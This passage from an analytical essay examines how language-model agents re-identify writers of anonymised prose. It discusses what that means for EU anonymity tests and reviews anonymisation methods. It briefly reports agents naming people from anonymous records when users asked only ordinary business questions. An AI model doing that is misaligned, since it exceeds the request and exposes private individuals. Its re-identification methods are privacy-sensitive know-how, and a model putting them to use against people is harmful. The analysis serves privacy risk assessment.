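Checking guesses by hand, as researchers did with the real Anthropic transcripts, avoids artificial data, but a convincing match can still be wrong. An independent test on Google search data shows how often this can happen. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's owner, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. Alphabet paid for the test, which d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*.

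The team took 98,501 named people from public sources such as conference programmes and tried to find their searches in six months of data from six countries. Google checked the proposed matches against the names on the accounts and returned only totals, so the team never learned which matches were right.

Google confirmed 93 of the 1,972 proposed matches. It could not confirm or rule out another 761, often because the searcher had not signed in. Precision was 4.7 per cent if those matches are counted as wrong and 7.7 per cent if they are excluded. Only about 11 per cent of the matches that a team member had reviewed were correct.

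The data contained fragments of at most three related searches, far less information than an interview provides. The hand-checked matches in the Anthropic transcripts are therefore probably much more reliable. But a team without Google's help might have reported 21 times as many re-identifications as Google could confirm.

A dispute over the 2010 US census concerned the same problem. The Census Bureau reconstructed individual records from its published tables, then matched them to an outside file by census block, sex and age. This attached a name to 77 per cent of the population. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022) objects that such unconfirmed matches give "little or no confidence" that the names are right.

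### When few people can be found

A test with perfect ground truth can still mislead if everyone in it has a match. The formula from the previous section, precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*), corrects for this by including *π*, the share of people who have a match. Among those people, *T* is the share the attack names correctly (recall) and *M* is the share it names wrongly. *F* is the share of people without a match for whom the attack names someone. *T*, *M* and *F* don't depend on *π*, so researchers can measure them once and calculate precision for any dataset.

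Suppose *T* is 0.5, *M* is 0.02 and *F* is 0.001. The table applies these illustrative rates to a million people.

| Share with a match (*π*) | People with a match | Named correctly | Named wrongly, with a match | Named wrongly, without a match | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 990 | 81% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 1,000 | 5% |

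The attack is the same in every row, but precision falls sharply in the last one because a one-in-a-thousand error rate, applied to almost a million people, produces far more wrong names than the 50 correct ones.

Yet the previous section's estimate for the attack on Reddit histories, which leaves out the tournament stage, was about 9 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision with matches just as rare. The two results are compatible because *T*, *M* and *F* all depend on the confidence threshold. A stricter threshold removes nearly all the wrong names but also most of the correct ones. In the last row, the attack would name nine of the 100 people correctly and could give at most one wrong name in the whole million.

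The estimate must come from a threshold at which the attack named none of the 5,000 people without a match in the experiment, because even one wrong name among them would have pushed the calculated precision far below 90 per cent. But zero errors in 5,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 in 5,000. At that rate, the attack would produce 600 wrong names for every nine right ones, a precision of 1.5 per cent. The experiment shows only that some true matches can be distinguished from thousands of false ones. Lermen and colleagues note that the estimate is noisy when *π* is small.

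### k-anonymity

Two older measures of privacy can be calculated without carrying out an attack. One is *k*-anonymity. A table is *k*-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least *k* − 1 others. If *k* is 5, an attacker who knows someone's age band, sex and district finds at least five records that fit, and has at most a one-in-five chance of picking the right one. The measure has a known weakness even for tables. If all the matching records list the same illness, the attacker learns the person's illness without knowing which record is theirs.

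To apply *k*-anonymity, someone has to decide which columns an attacker could use. Prose has no columns, and almost any remark could help identify the speaker. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) adds that the details in a text are statistically dependent, so multiplying their separate frequencies gives the wrong answer.

*Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) estimates *k*, the number of people in the world who fit a text. A language model lists the personal details in the text, works out which of them depend on each other, and estimates what share of the relevant group has each one. For example, if the text describes a mother who works in technology in a certain town, the model estimates the share of mothers among the town's technology workers. Multiplying these shares by the world population gives *k*.

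The estimate was within a factor of five of the researchers' own figure 73 per cent of the time. That margin is wide when *k* is small, because a true value of 5 could be estimated as 1 or 25. Even a *k* of 1 does not mean that any stranger could identify the writer. Zheng and colleagues point out that this may take a friend who already knows about the events in the post.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) use *k* to test anonymisation tools. They generated texts from real US census records, so they can calculate how many Americans share the attributes that a model still infers after a tool has processed the text. They count a person as re-identified if the model recovers a direct identifier, or if the attributes it infers give it a better than one-in-five chance of picking the right person. This measure is more informative than the share of identifiers removed. A tool that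 deletes someone's sex and state but leaves their date of birth has removed two of the three identifiers, even though date of birth reveals the most.

In *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026) propose a version of *k* that depends on the particular attacker. The auditor starts with documents whose subjects are known. The attacker ranks the candidates for each document, and the auditor sets a cut-off that keeps the right person on the shortlist for, say, 95 per cent of documents. The auditor then applies the same cut-off to a new document to find the set of people who remain plausible. A small set means high risk.

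On 1,268 court records, the typical set contained all 1,268 candidates when the attacker had only basic case information, and one candidate when the attacker had keywords from each case. The same text can therefore have different values of *k*, depending on what the attacker knows. The 95 per cent is also an average over documents and doesn't hold for each one separately.

### Differential privacy

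Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect what a publisher releases. The publisher adds random noise, and for any possible result and any person:

probability of the result with the person's data ≤ *e*^ε × probability without it

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. If ε is 0.1, including or leaving out someone's data makes any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. A publisher could use this method to release the number of interviewees who work nights, adding a little noise to the count.

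The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever the attacker knows or does, including searching the web with an agent. Lermen and colleagues write that differential privacy and *k*-anonymity both assume attackers who use direct matching or statistical queries, which is fair for *k*-anonymity but not for differential privacy. Differential privacy is hard to apply to an interview because an interview is about one person. A procedure that produced nearly the same transcript whoever had been speaking would protect the speaker but make the transcript worthless. A publisher can instead generate synthetic text that imitates a whole collection, but Krčo and colleagues note that this requires many documents.

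### Answers the model has already seen

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test material or its answers. The Hacker News test is especially prone to this. The researchers deleted the link between each account and its LinkedIn profile, which a real pseudonymous account would not have, but the model may have been trained on the original page, where the link was public.

Lermen and colleagues suspect that the models' training data includes Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles. They also argue that memory alone cannot explain their results, because more reasoning effort improved them. However, Desai and colleagues found that more reasoning effort also helps a model name people who are only slightly familiar to it. This weakens the argument, because some of the improvement could come from memory.

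Wen and Li excluded the Reddit forum they had drawn on from the search results, but they could not remove it from what the models had already learned. Running the same models without web search shows how much they can do from memory. A publisher should not discount every success that relies on memory, because a model that recalls an interviewee's published work is a real danger to that person. Such successes are misleading when the model had learned the link that the researchers deleted. To prevent misuse, Wen and Li have not released the interviews and plan to let researchers test models through a hosted service, which should also help keep the answers out of later models' training data.

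### Average risk and the most exposed person

D'Entremont and colleagues found searches by 93 of the 98,501 people they looked for, or 0.094 per cent, and judged the risk insignificant because it was below their threshold of 0.47 per cent. They derived that threshold from a limit of 5 per cent, the strictest in the standards they consulted. They raised the limit because legal and technical safeguards make an attack less likely, then lowered it to allow for data errors, failed verification and the possibility of five teams attacking separately. If every match that Google could not settle were correct, the rate would be 0.87 per cent, which is above the threshold.

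The average also depends on how much time the attackers spend on each person. The team spent 283 hours in all, or about ten seconds per person. D'Entremont and colleagues also describe a test for the UK's Office for National Statistics, in which researchers spent about three hours or more on each of 50 people in a labour survey. They correctly matched 12 per cent using open sources, and 24 per cent with purchased data. The datasets are too different for a direct comparison, but someone looking for one particular person would spend more than ten seconds.

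Alphabet had earlier reported identifying several people in under two hours in data prepared under a draft of the rules, although the European Commission disputed how realistic its tests were. The average risk of re-identification in a dataset can be low even if a few people in it can be identified quickly, because some people are much more exposed than others. This matters legally because the EDPB's draft treats a whole dataset as containing personal data if one person in it remains identifiable.

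*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) separates out the most exposed people, who are the only ones of their sex and age band in their census block and differ from their neighbours in race or ethnicity. Most other people's race or ethnicity could be guessed correctly from their neighbours'. Because that guess fails for the exposed group, a correct answer is much stronger evidence that the published data revealed the information.

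### What a publisher should ask for

A publisher that knows who its interviewees are can check an independent team's guesses, as Google did. The team should report how many people it named correctly, how many it named wrongly, how many it left unnamed, and how many guesses nobody could confirm or rule out. It should also estimate what share of the interviewees have any public trace, because precision depends on it.

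The results apply only to the attacker tested, so the report has to specify the model, its tools, the candidate pool and the date, and give separate results for runs without web search. Huang and colleagues recalibrate whenever any part of the attack changes, and a publisher would similarly need to test again when a much stronger model comes out. The report should also include the cost of the attack. D'Entremont and colleagues spent about three hours, or €105 in labour, per confirmed match, and concluded that this would not deter an attacker.

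Before publication, the most useful result is a list of the interviews in which testers came closest to identifying someone, so that the publisher can edit or withhold them. An overall re-identification rate cannot replace this list, especially if the rate comes from a small sample. If a team tests 100 interviews chosen at random from 10,000 and identifies nobody, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, or 300 people.

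## What cheap re-identification does to the recipient test

A recipient that wants to treat data as anonymous has to show that its chance of identifying anyone is insignificant in reality. It can argue that identification would take disproportionate effort, be impossible in practice, or break the law. Cheap language-model agents have weakened the argument from effort the most and the argument from law the least. How much they weaken the recipient's case depends on whether the data contain clues that also appear in public sources.

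### Effort

Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile. At that price, a recipient of the 1,104 comments in the SRB case could try to identify every author for about $1,100 to $4,400. A human investigator who needed three hours per author would take 3,312 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. One agent working through the comments in sequence would finish in 13 to 79 hours at the speeds of Wen and Li's five best configurations.

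These are the costs of trying, and most attempts might fail. If an agent identified who wrote 1 per cent of the comments, the recipient would learn 11 names for roughly $100 to $400 each. d'Entremont and colleagues thought €105 per confirmed match would not deter anyone. A recipient curious about a single comment would pay only for that one. The browsing and searching that the CJEU accepted as reasonable effort in *OC* would take an agent minutes.

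The EDPB takes a similar view in paragraphs 92 and 93 of its draft guidelines. It says the time and cost of running existing techniques "would not generally be prohibitive", and it expects agentic AI to reduce both further. It says the remaining difficulty is obtaining the additional information, especially when this is scattered or hard to locate, though AI may speed up gathering it from public sources. Effort therefore remains a good argument against identifiability when the missing facts are in a hospital's files or a company's staff records, which a web search does not reach, but a poor one when they are on a conference website.

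### Impossibility

Recipients used to differ in their skills as well as in the information they held. The difference in skill now matters much less, because a small charity and a large consultancy can use the same model. The EDPB already takes into account help that a recipient could easily hire, and subscribing to an agent is easier than hiring a specialist.

Recipients may still hold different information. A consultancy whose client list includes some of the bank's shareholders could compare the comments with that list, while a charity without such a list could not. The list can matter more than skill because it narrows the pool of candidates, and matching works best when the pool is small.

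The EDPB offers two ways to assess anonymity. The contextual approach examines what each relevant holder can do to identify people. The simplified approach ignores the differences between holders, so it may treat data as personal even when the data are anonymous for some holders. For prose containing clues that can be followed on the open web, the two approaches now give almost the same answer, since everyone has much the same means of following them. The choice matters more for tightly controlled data. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, prefer the simplified approach for anything that a holder publishes or passes on freely, and consider the contextual approach suitable inside a secure environment.

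Identification is still impossible in practice when no public information links a text to its writer. Even in AgentDoxx, where everyone had a public web page, searches often missed the right person. An agent has nothing to search for if a shareholder objects to a valuation in general terms and has never discussed the bank in public. Such a comment is anonymous to everyone except the key holder and people with private knowledge of the writer, so the recipient's own limitations hardly matter.

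### Legal prohibition

A ban still applies when tools get cheaper, but the EDPB's assumption that people obey the law is easier to rebut when breaking it costs $4 and is hard to detect. If an employee copies a few sentences into a chatbot on a personal phone, the sender of the data will probably never know.

A ban is also less effective against unintentional identification. In Ko and colleagues' tests, agents sometimes linked an anonymous record to a named person when the user had asked only an ordinary business question. The EDPB recognises that re-identification techniques "could be used intentionally or unintentionally". A recipient could obey a rule against attempting re-identification and still learn a name, unless the rule also controls which other data the recipient's tools can access.

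The European Commission has adopted such a rule for the Google search data that Alphabet must share with rivals. As d'Entremont and colleagues explain, a rival search engine must keep the data in a segregated environment, where nobody may query them together with another dataset or copy them into one. It must also submit to audits, with the first audit report due within six months of access.

It is unclear whether this counts as a legal ban. The Commission's decision requires the restrictions, but they bind the rivals through contracts with Alphabet. In *Anonymous in Name Only*, Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) regard the restrictions as contractual promises and say such promises cannot make data anonymous or stop a malicious insider. The EDPB's passage on contracts relies partly on the parties' freedom to revise them, a reason that is weaker when a regulator has dictated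 the terms.

### The three criteria applied to prose

One of the three criteria in the EDPB's technical test, *No Record Isolation*, requires that the data contain no combination of attributes unique to one person. Freshfields' *Anonymous or not?* (2026) gives the example of an office where several people work in finance and several leave after 8 pm, but only one does both.

*No Linkage* requires that nobody could link a record to another that certainly or very likely relates to the same person. A customer file with birth year, sex and rough location fails this test if a marketing database lists the same details next to names.

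*No Inference* requires that the data allow no "specific and meaningful" inference. An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights and interests and depend on the data, not on general knowledge. In the EDPB's example, a company publishes that it pays its engineers €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them earn €480,000 between them, so anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

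Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the assessor has to check whether the failure allows anyone to identify a person.

Almost any comment longer than a sentence or two is unique, so a collection of prose fails No Record Isolation. The result then depends on what else identification requires, which d'Entremont and colleagues find ambiguous in the draft. It could mean that a record singles someone out merely by being unique in the whole population, or that it does so only if the holder also has reasonable access to information connecting the record to a person. They favour the second reading because the GDPR's test is whether identification is reasonably likely. Sánchez and colleagues put more weight on uniqueness. They found that about 44 per cent of the Irish search records were unique when the date was included, and concluded that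 the Commission's measures meet none of the three criteria.

For prose, the correct reading must be the one that requires a connection to a person. Otherwise nearly all free text would be personal data for everyone, and the Court could not have accepted that the SRB's comments might be anonymous for Deloitte. Whether a text is personal data for a recipient therefore depends on what an agent can find on the web.

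An agent may find only a partial link, such as one from an interview to a paper with five authors. The EDPB would then have the assessor combine the interview with the paper and apply the criteria again. A remark in the interview about supervising a doctoral student might rule out all but one of the five.

Attribute inference does not by itself violate No Inference. If a model places an anonymous runner in Glasgow and estimates their age as 28, the result is not yet information about an identifiable person. The EDPB still asks assessors to examine such inferences because they can help identify the runner.

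### One person is enough

Under paragraph 36 of the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for everyone in it. Paragraph 87 adds that a technique can count as successful even if it works against only one person. Under this standard, small individual risks add up quickly. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of being identified, the chance of at least one identification is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 1,104 records, using hypothetical values of *p*.

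| Chance for each record | Expected identifications | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 67% |
| 0.01% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.0046% (1 in 21,500) | 0.05 | 5% |

Real records are not independent, because the same tool searches the same web for all of them. If identifications cluster, the chance of at least one is lower than the table shows, although the expected number stays the same. The risk is also unevenly spread. If the village pharmacist has a 90 per cent chance of being identified and everyone else has none, the average is 0.08 per cent, but the dataset clearly fails the test.

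The EDPB does not explain whether the test concerns each person's own chance of being identified or the chance that somebody in the dataset is identified. Its wording suggests each person's own chance, so a dataset with a risk of 0.1 per cent for everybody might pass despite the 67 per cent chance that somebody is identified. If the combined chance counted, large datasets would fail because of their size alone, since at least one identification is practically certain with 10,000 records at 0.1 per cent each. The threshold of 0.47 per cent that d'Entremont and colleagues used would allow about five identifications among 1,104 people. Sánchez and colleagues object to any reasoning from small percentages, because even 0.1 per cent of the population covered by the search data is hundreds of thousands of people.

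Looking at each person's own chance of being re-identified is more workable, but a publisher then needs evidence about each person, which most tests don't provide. Brännvall and colleagues point out that tests typically gain statistical strength by pooling many records and reveal much less about any one of them. They also warn that a failed attempt may only mean the test was too weak, and want every test report to state the smallest risk the test could have detected.

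### Knowing which guess is right

The EDPB allows one important defence. In its Example 20, someone uses a dataset about a large organisation's employees to infer their salaries. The inference is reliable for only one employee, and the person can only guess which one. The EDPB concludes that the technique is not effective enough to violate No Inference. By the same reasoning, a recipient could argue that an agent that produces a few right names among many wrong ones has identified nobody.

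That defence fails if the agent's confidence indicates which of its answers are correct. In Desai and colleagues' tests on publicly available texts, most of Claude Fable 5.2's answers were wrong, but 87 per cent of its more confident ones were correct.

The EDPB requires only that the result be reliable enough, in the circumstances, for someone to distinguish people and treat them differently. An employer who wanted to know which employee had complained might well act on a name that was 87 per cent likely to be right.

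Example 20 remains a good defence when each record reveals little. In the Google search data, few of the matches that a team member reviewed were correct, so even careful human judgement did not pick out the correct ones. Confidence scores are also less reliable if few people in a dataset have any public trace.

### Anonymity that expires

The EDPB notes in paragraph 35 that the likelihood of re-identification typically rises over time. If it stops being insignificant, the data become personal again, even if the files have not changed, and the controller is accountable for what it does with the data.

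The change can be quick. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 outperformed a model released less than two months earlier. Results also vary between models available at the same time. Li and colleagues compared several similar ways of editing 53 re-identifiable interviews. Depending on the method, GPT-5.1 could still re-identify between 3 and 11 of them, and GPT-5.4-mini between 9 and 14. A publisher that had tested only with GPT-5.1 would have underestimated the risk.

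Additional information that becomes available later can make a person identifiable, just as a new model can. The Anthropic scientist whose main project still seemed to be under review may become identifiable once the paper appears, even if the agent does not improve.

The EDPB calls periodic reassessment good practice but does not make it a general duty. Organisations that assessed their data under the 2014 opinion need not repeat the assessment just because new guidelines exist. But a holder that never checks still bears the risk that its data have become personal. The draft guidelines also tell assessors to consider reasonably foreseeable technology and to build in safety margins, so a recipient that plans to keep interviews for five years cannot rely only on today's models failing to re-identify the interviewees. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*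 (2026) therefore advises against treating anonymisation as "one and done".

### Where the recipient test still works

Re-identification by language models does not make all data personal for everyone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Comments to the FCC* (2014) compared the claim that no de-identified data are safe to arguing that no door is reasonably secure because some locks have been broken. The comparison is fair if one considers which data the new tools can re-identify. Agents are good at following clues in prose to public pages, but many datasets contain no prose and correspond to no public page.

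In the EDPB's example, a medical research table groups diagnoses with sex, year of birth and a shortened postcode. Someone who knew those last three details about a patient, and knew that the patient was in the table, could link the patient to a diagnosis. The research institute considers its own staff, hackers, public authorities and accidental recipients, and concludes that none of them would know who was in the table. An agent would help them only if it could find a list of the patients.

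Secure access can protect richer data. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that trains a model on a telephone operator's de-identified records inside the operator's controlled environment. The company's staff have defined roles, the system logs their access, and they cannot bring in outside data. The records may then be anonymous for the company but still personal data for the operator. An agent working there could not search the web, but a model could still identify some people from what it learned in training. The environment therefore has to control which models people use as well as which websites they can reach.

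Another argument, made in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Making Perfect De-Identification the Enemy of Good De-Identification*, is that an attacker must get around the safeguards and then re-identify someone, and is unlikely to do both. d'Entremont and colleagues express this as the probability of an attack multiplied by the probability that it succeeds. A 5 per cent chance of an attack and a 2 per cent chance of success would give a risk of 0.1 per cent.

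The arithmetic is sound, but cheap agents raise both the chance that someone attempts re-identification, since an attempt costs a few dollars, and the chance that it works. An authorised employee who can already read the comments also doesn't have to get past the access controls.

The best argument for recipients is that the law concerns means reasonably *likely to be used*, and a consultant hired to assess a valuation gains nothing from learning who wrote each comment. The EDPB distrusts arguments from lack of motivation, but it considers the risks to the person doing the identifying. When re-identification takes almost no effort, those risks are the main deterrent left. They are substantial for a regulated firm that keeps access logs and could lose its clients, but small for an anonymous individual who has downloaded a public dataset.

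Legal writers disagree about how much room the test should leave for such distinctions. Burton, in *Rethinking Personal Data*, a guest post on the Future of Privacy Forum's site, welcomes the SRB judgment as a departure from the regulators' "dogmatic approach" and expects it to encourage investment in privacy technology. But *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB* notes that pseudonymisation, which the GDPR treats as a security measure, may now take shared data outside the GDPR altogether. Sánchez and colleagues would require anonymisation to prevent unequivocal re-identification in every case. Stalla-Bourdillon, who also worked on the Google search test, describes the wider problem as finding a definition of personal data that covers neither too much nor too little. As agents get better at re-identification, the same definition covers more prose.

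### Opinion surveys

In paragraph 65, the EDPB suggests that answers to an opinion survey may meet the No Linkage criterion if, among other things, they contain no demographic data that someone could trace to a person. The idea is that nobody has recorded the same information about the respondent elsewhere.

This is plausible for tick-box answers, because a score of 4 out of 5 for a bank's customer service probably appears nowhere else and fits many people. It is much less plausible for written answers. The Anthropic interviews asked scientists about their work, and Li used the answers to find published papers. Leaving out demographic questions does not solve the problem, because models can infer age, occupation and location from ordinary remarks.

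People also tend to repeat their opinions. A shareholder who complains to a public authority about a bank's valuation may have made the same complaint in similar words in a newspaper or on a forum. If someone posts a lot, their written survey answer can resemble what they have already posted under their name or a pseudonym, and a model may recognise them from the text alone.

Even numerical answers can reveal opinions without any linkage. In another of the EDPB's examples, a line manager learns that every member of the team answered a survey about company culture and that nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5. The manager then knows that each team member is critical of the culture. Paragraph 65 is therefore a reasonable guide for tick-box surveys of large groups, but the 1,104 comments in the SRB case were not tick-box answers.

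### When data become personal after transfer

Suppose an organisation sends coded comments to an independent consultant in September, when the consultant has no realistic way to identify the authors. In November, a new model can identify several of them. Under the EDPB's approach, the consultant now holds personal data, even if it has never used the model.

The consultant then needs a legal basis for keeping and using the comments, and also an exemption if they reveal matters such as health or political opinions. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* lists other duties that participants discussed, including security, breach notification, people's rights over their data and rules on international transfers. The consultant may also have to tell the people who wrote the comments that it holds them. Burton asks whether the original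 controller or later recipients must do this, and whether a recipient that cannot contact people can rely on an exception.

Requests from commenters for a copy or deletion of their comments create a further difficulty. The consultant has no duty under the GDPR to answer them while the comments are anonymous in its hands. Once the comments are personal data, Article 11 relieves a controller of some of these duties if it can show that it cannot identify the person, but the comments became personal because the consultant could identify who wrote them. Running an agent over the whole collection to find one person's comment would expose others. A better solution is for the person to supply the code or text of their own comment, since Article 11 allows people to provide information that identifies them.

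The sender's position changes less. The comments were always personal data for the sender, and it had to name the consultant as a recipient when it collected them. If the consultant is outside the EU, in a country whose data protection the EU hasn't recognised as adequate, the sender will usually need standard contractual clauses, which are approved terms for data transfers. Burton asks why a recipient that considers the data anonymous should accept such terms. A good reason is that the data could later become personal for the recipient. The contract can also specify who will repeat the tests, how often, and whether the recipient must return or delete the data if someone becomes identifiable.

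This change of status doesn't arise for a recipient that works on the sender's behalf, because the EDPB would treat the data as personal for that recipient from the start. Commentators disagree about whether Deloitte, the recipient in the SRB case, worked on the sender's behalf. Burton thinks the Court's reasoning assumed that Deloitte had a degree of independence, while Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* describes the case as about sharing data with a processor, the GDPR's term for someone who handles data on a controller's behalf.

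Passing the comments on is even riskier, because the test in paragraph 21 is whether anyone can rule out that the next holder could identify who wrote them. Agents are on general sale, so a recipient can hardly rule that out for prose that contains searchable clues.

The EDPB also considers security incidents. If a leaked key makes people identifiable, the organisation that suffered the leak has to work out whether it must notify the regulator and the people affected. The release of a better model is not a security incident, so nobody has to tell the consultant that its comments have become personal data.

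## Removing names and rewriting text

A controller can edit texts before passing them on, so that fewer of them become identifiable when a better model comes out. The usual edit is entity masking, the automatic removal of names, places, organisations and similar items. Newer methods use language models to rewrite the text until other models can no longer identify the speaker. The table shows the main types of edit applied to an invented sentence from an interview about AI at work.

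| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| None | I'm a children's nurse at St Osric's in Hull, I use AI to draft the rotas, and on my days off I restore the lifeboat my father crewed. |
| Entity masking | I'm a children's nurse at [ORGANISATION] in [PLACE], I use AI to draft the rotas, and on my days off I restore the lifeboat my father crewed. |
| Masking and paraphrase | I nurse children at [ORGANISATION] in [PLACE]. AI helps me write the rotas, and in my free time I'm doing up the lifeboat my dad served on. |
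| Redaction of identifying passages | I'm a [REDACTED], I use AI to draft the rotas, and on my days off I [REDACTED]. |
| Generalisation | I work in healthcare, I use AI to draft the rotas, and on my days off I have a practical hobby. |
| Generalisation that keeps one chosen fact, here occupation | I'm a children's nurse, I use AI to draft the rotas, and on my days off I have a practical hobby. |
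| False details | I'm a dental nurse at Marlow House in Bristol, I use AI to draft the rotas, and on my days off I restore the tram my father drove. |
| Heavy random noise | I'm a winter clerk at St Martin in doubt, we use rain to open the rotas, and on her doors off they carry the window my river crewed. |

### Why masking misses people

Masking software usually combines fixed rules, which catch items such as phone numbers and email addresses, with a program that has learned to recognise names and places in text. In the example, it removes the hospital and the city but leaves the description of a children's nurse who is restoring their father's lifeboat, because that description contains no names. If a local newspaper has covered the restoration, one search could identify the nurse.

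The software looks for certain kinds of words, so it misses combinations of ordinary words and clues that depend on outside knowledge. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wrote about walking over to see the "left shark thing" after their final exams. The comment names no place, but "left shark" refers to the half-time show at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the comment reveals where the writer was and roughly how old they are.

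Removing one clue may also achieve nothing if another reveals the same fact. In another of their examples, someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are now 25, and either statement alone reveals the person's age.

### What survives in real documents

Medical notes contain many clues that masking software does not search for. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) tested three masking tools on notes about heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. They trained a model to match each masked note to a patient's record, which could include date of birth, sex, address and race. Even after the best tool had masked everything it recognised as identifying, the model matched 9 per cent of the notes to the right patient in a database of several thousand.

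The 9 per cent figure applies to an attacker with unusual advantages. The model was trained on notes from the same hospital and could search the hospital's patient database, which few outsiders could do. The researchers also chose notes containing many identifying details. However, the model was tiny by current standards and processed only the first few hundred words of each note. The result is most relevant to a recipient that already has a list of the patients, such as an insurer.

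A court decision is harder to protect if journalists or the court have published other accounts of the case. When Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus tested language models on court decisions in 2024, the models mostly failed to name the people involved. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) gave their system a collection of background documents to search. For each masked item in turn, the system finds passages that seem relevant, and a language model uses them to guess the missing words.

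The system recovered up to 80 per cent of the masked items in tests on Wikipedia biographies, rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and synthetic medical notes. Its accuracy rose with the amount of background material, and the highest level included the original document. Even without the original rulings, the 100 documents the system retrieved for a case contained about 65 per cent of the masked items on average. But the researchers had added three invented articles about each test case, including a news story, and many real cases get no such coverage.

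Chat logs have the same weakness. Ko and colleagues used an agent to identify a member of their own group by name from masked ChatGPT conversations.

### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

Staab and colleagues proposed adversarial anonymisation, in which one model attacks the text and another repairs it. The attacking model tries to infer eight attributes, such as age and location, and explains which words it relied on. The repairing model then removes or generalises those words. If *tᵢ* is the text at round *i* and *Aᵢ* is the set of inferences from it, the loop is:

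*Aᵢ* = attack(*tᵢ*), then *tᵢ₊₁* = rewrite(*tᵢ*, *Aᵢ*)

It stops when the attacking model can no longer infer anything or after a fixed number of rounds.

The researchers tested the loop on comments by 426 real Reddit users. GPT-4 inferred 86.7 per cent of the labelled attributes from the original comments and 66.3 per cent after masking with a commercial Microsoft tool. After five rounds of adversarial anonymisation, it inferred 41.6 per cent. Five rounds of rewriting without the attacking model's explanations protected the text less than two rounds with them.

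The remaining 41.6 per cent is partly broad facts that barely narrow the search. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still infer the country in 46 per cent of the cases labelled by country, but the city in only 1.3 per cent of those labelled by city. GPT-4 also got some answers right by relying on stereotypes. For example, it could guess that someone writing about lipstick was a woman even after the rewriting had removed every direct sign of her sex.

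The rewritten comments were also much easier to read than masked ones. In a study with 50 participants, most raters considered 93 per cent of the rewritten texts usable in an online conversation, compared with 37 per cent of the masked ones. Each round cost less than $0.035 per comment.

*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loop but gives the rewriting model a false value for an attribute, such as an age of 45 for someone who is 30, and has it insert hints that point to that value. The loop stops as soon as the attacking model guesses wrong, so most texts need only one rewrite. On synthetic conversations, the attacker's accuracy fell from 71.2 to 7.2 per cent.

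That result overstates the protection, because the same small model, Phi-3-small, both rewrote the text and carried out the final attack. When other models rewrote the text, the attacker's accuracy was between 13.5 and 15.4 per cent. In a later test, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025, *Look Twice before You Leap*) found that IncogniText still reduced the accuracy of a much larger attacker, DeepSeek-V3.2, from 44 to 12 per cent.

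Another method, RUPTA, tries to keep the text useful for a particular task. Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models*, use one model to score privacy and another to score usefulness. The privacy model lists its best guesses at who the text is about, and the score is higher the further down the list the right name appears. It is highest if the name is missing from the list. A third model edits the text according to a strict order of priority. Version *x* is better than version *y* if

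privacy(*x*) > privacy(*y*), or privacy(*x*) = privacy(*y*) and usefulness(*x*) > usefulness(*y*)

RUPTA therefore improves privacy until the right name is no longer among the guesses, and only then tries to make the text more useful.

The test used celebrity biographies, and the task was to classify each person's occupation. Using GPT-4, RUPTA and adversarial anonymisation protected the biographies about equally well, and the attacker still identified about 53 per cent of the celebrities. But a classifier got the occupation right for 96 per cent of RUPTA's texts, compared with 92 per cent of those from adversarial anonymisation. RUPTA's advantage depends on knowing in advance what the text will be used for. Someone who publishes interviews for other researchers usually doesn't know what questions they will ask.

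Most of these methods work best with a large commercial model, so the controller has to send the original text to an outside company to protect it. Duan and colleagues tried to avoid this by running adversarial anonymisation on Llama 3 8B, a small open model that fits on an ordinary graphics card. The model kept flagging clues that did not exist and deleting harmless text because of them, until little was left but a bland summary.

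Their solution adds a checking step between the attack and the rewrite. The same small model rates how well the text supports each suspected clue, and the rewriting step ignores any with too little support. The loop stops when no valid clues remain. The check works because a small model can judge a clue more easily than it can find one. When people reviewed a sample of the decisions, they found that the check had let through 95 per cent of the genuine clues, but about 42 per cent of what it let through were false alarms.

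Duan and colleagues measure the trade-off between privacy and usefulness by dividing the usefulness lost by the fall in the attacker's success rate. On synthetic Reddit conversations, the basic loop reduced the success rate from 44.4 to 19.5 per cent and usefulness from 100 to 73 per cent. With the check, the success rate was 21.3 per cent and usefulness was 88 per cent. The check therefore reduced the usefulness lost for each percentage-point fall in the success rate from about 1.1 points to 0.5.

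### Adding random noise

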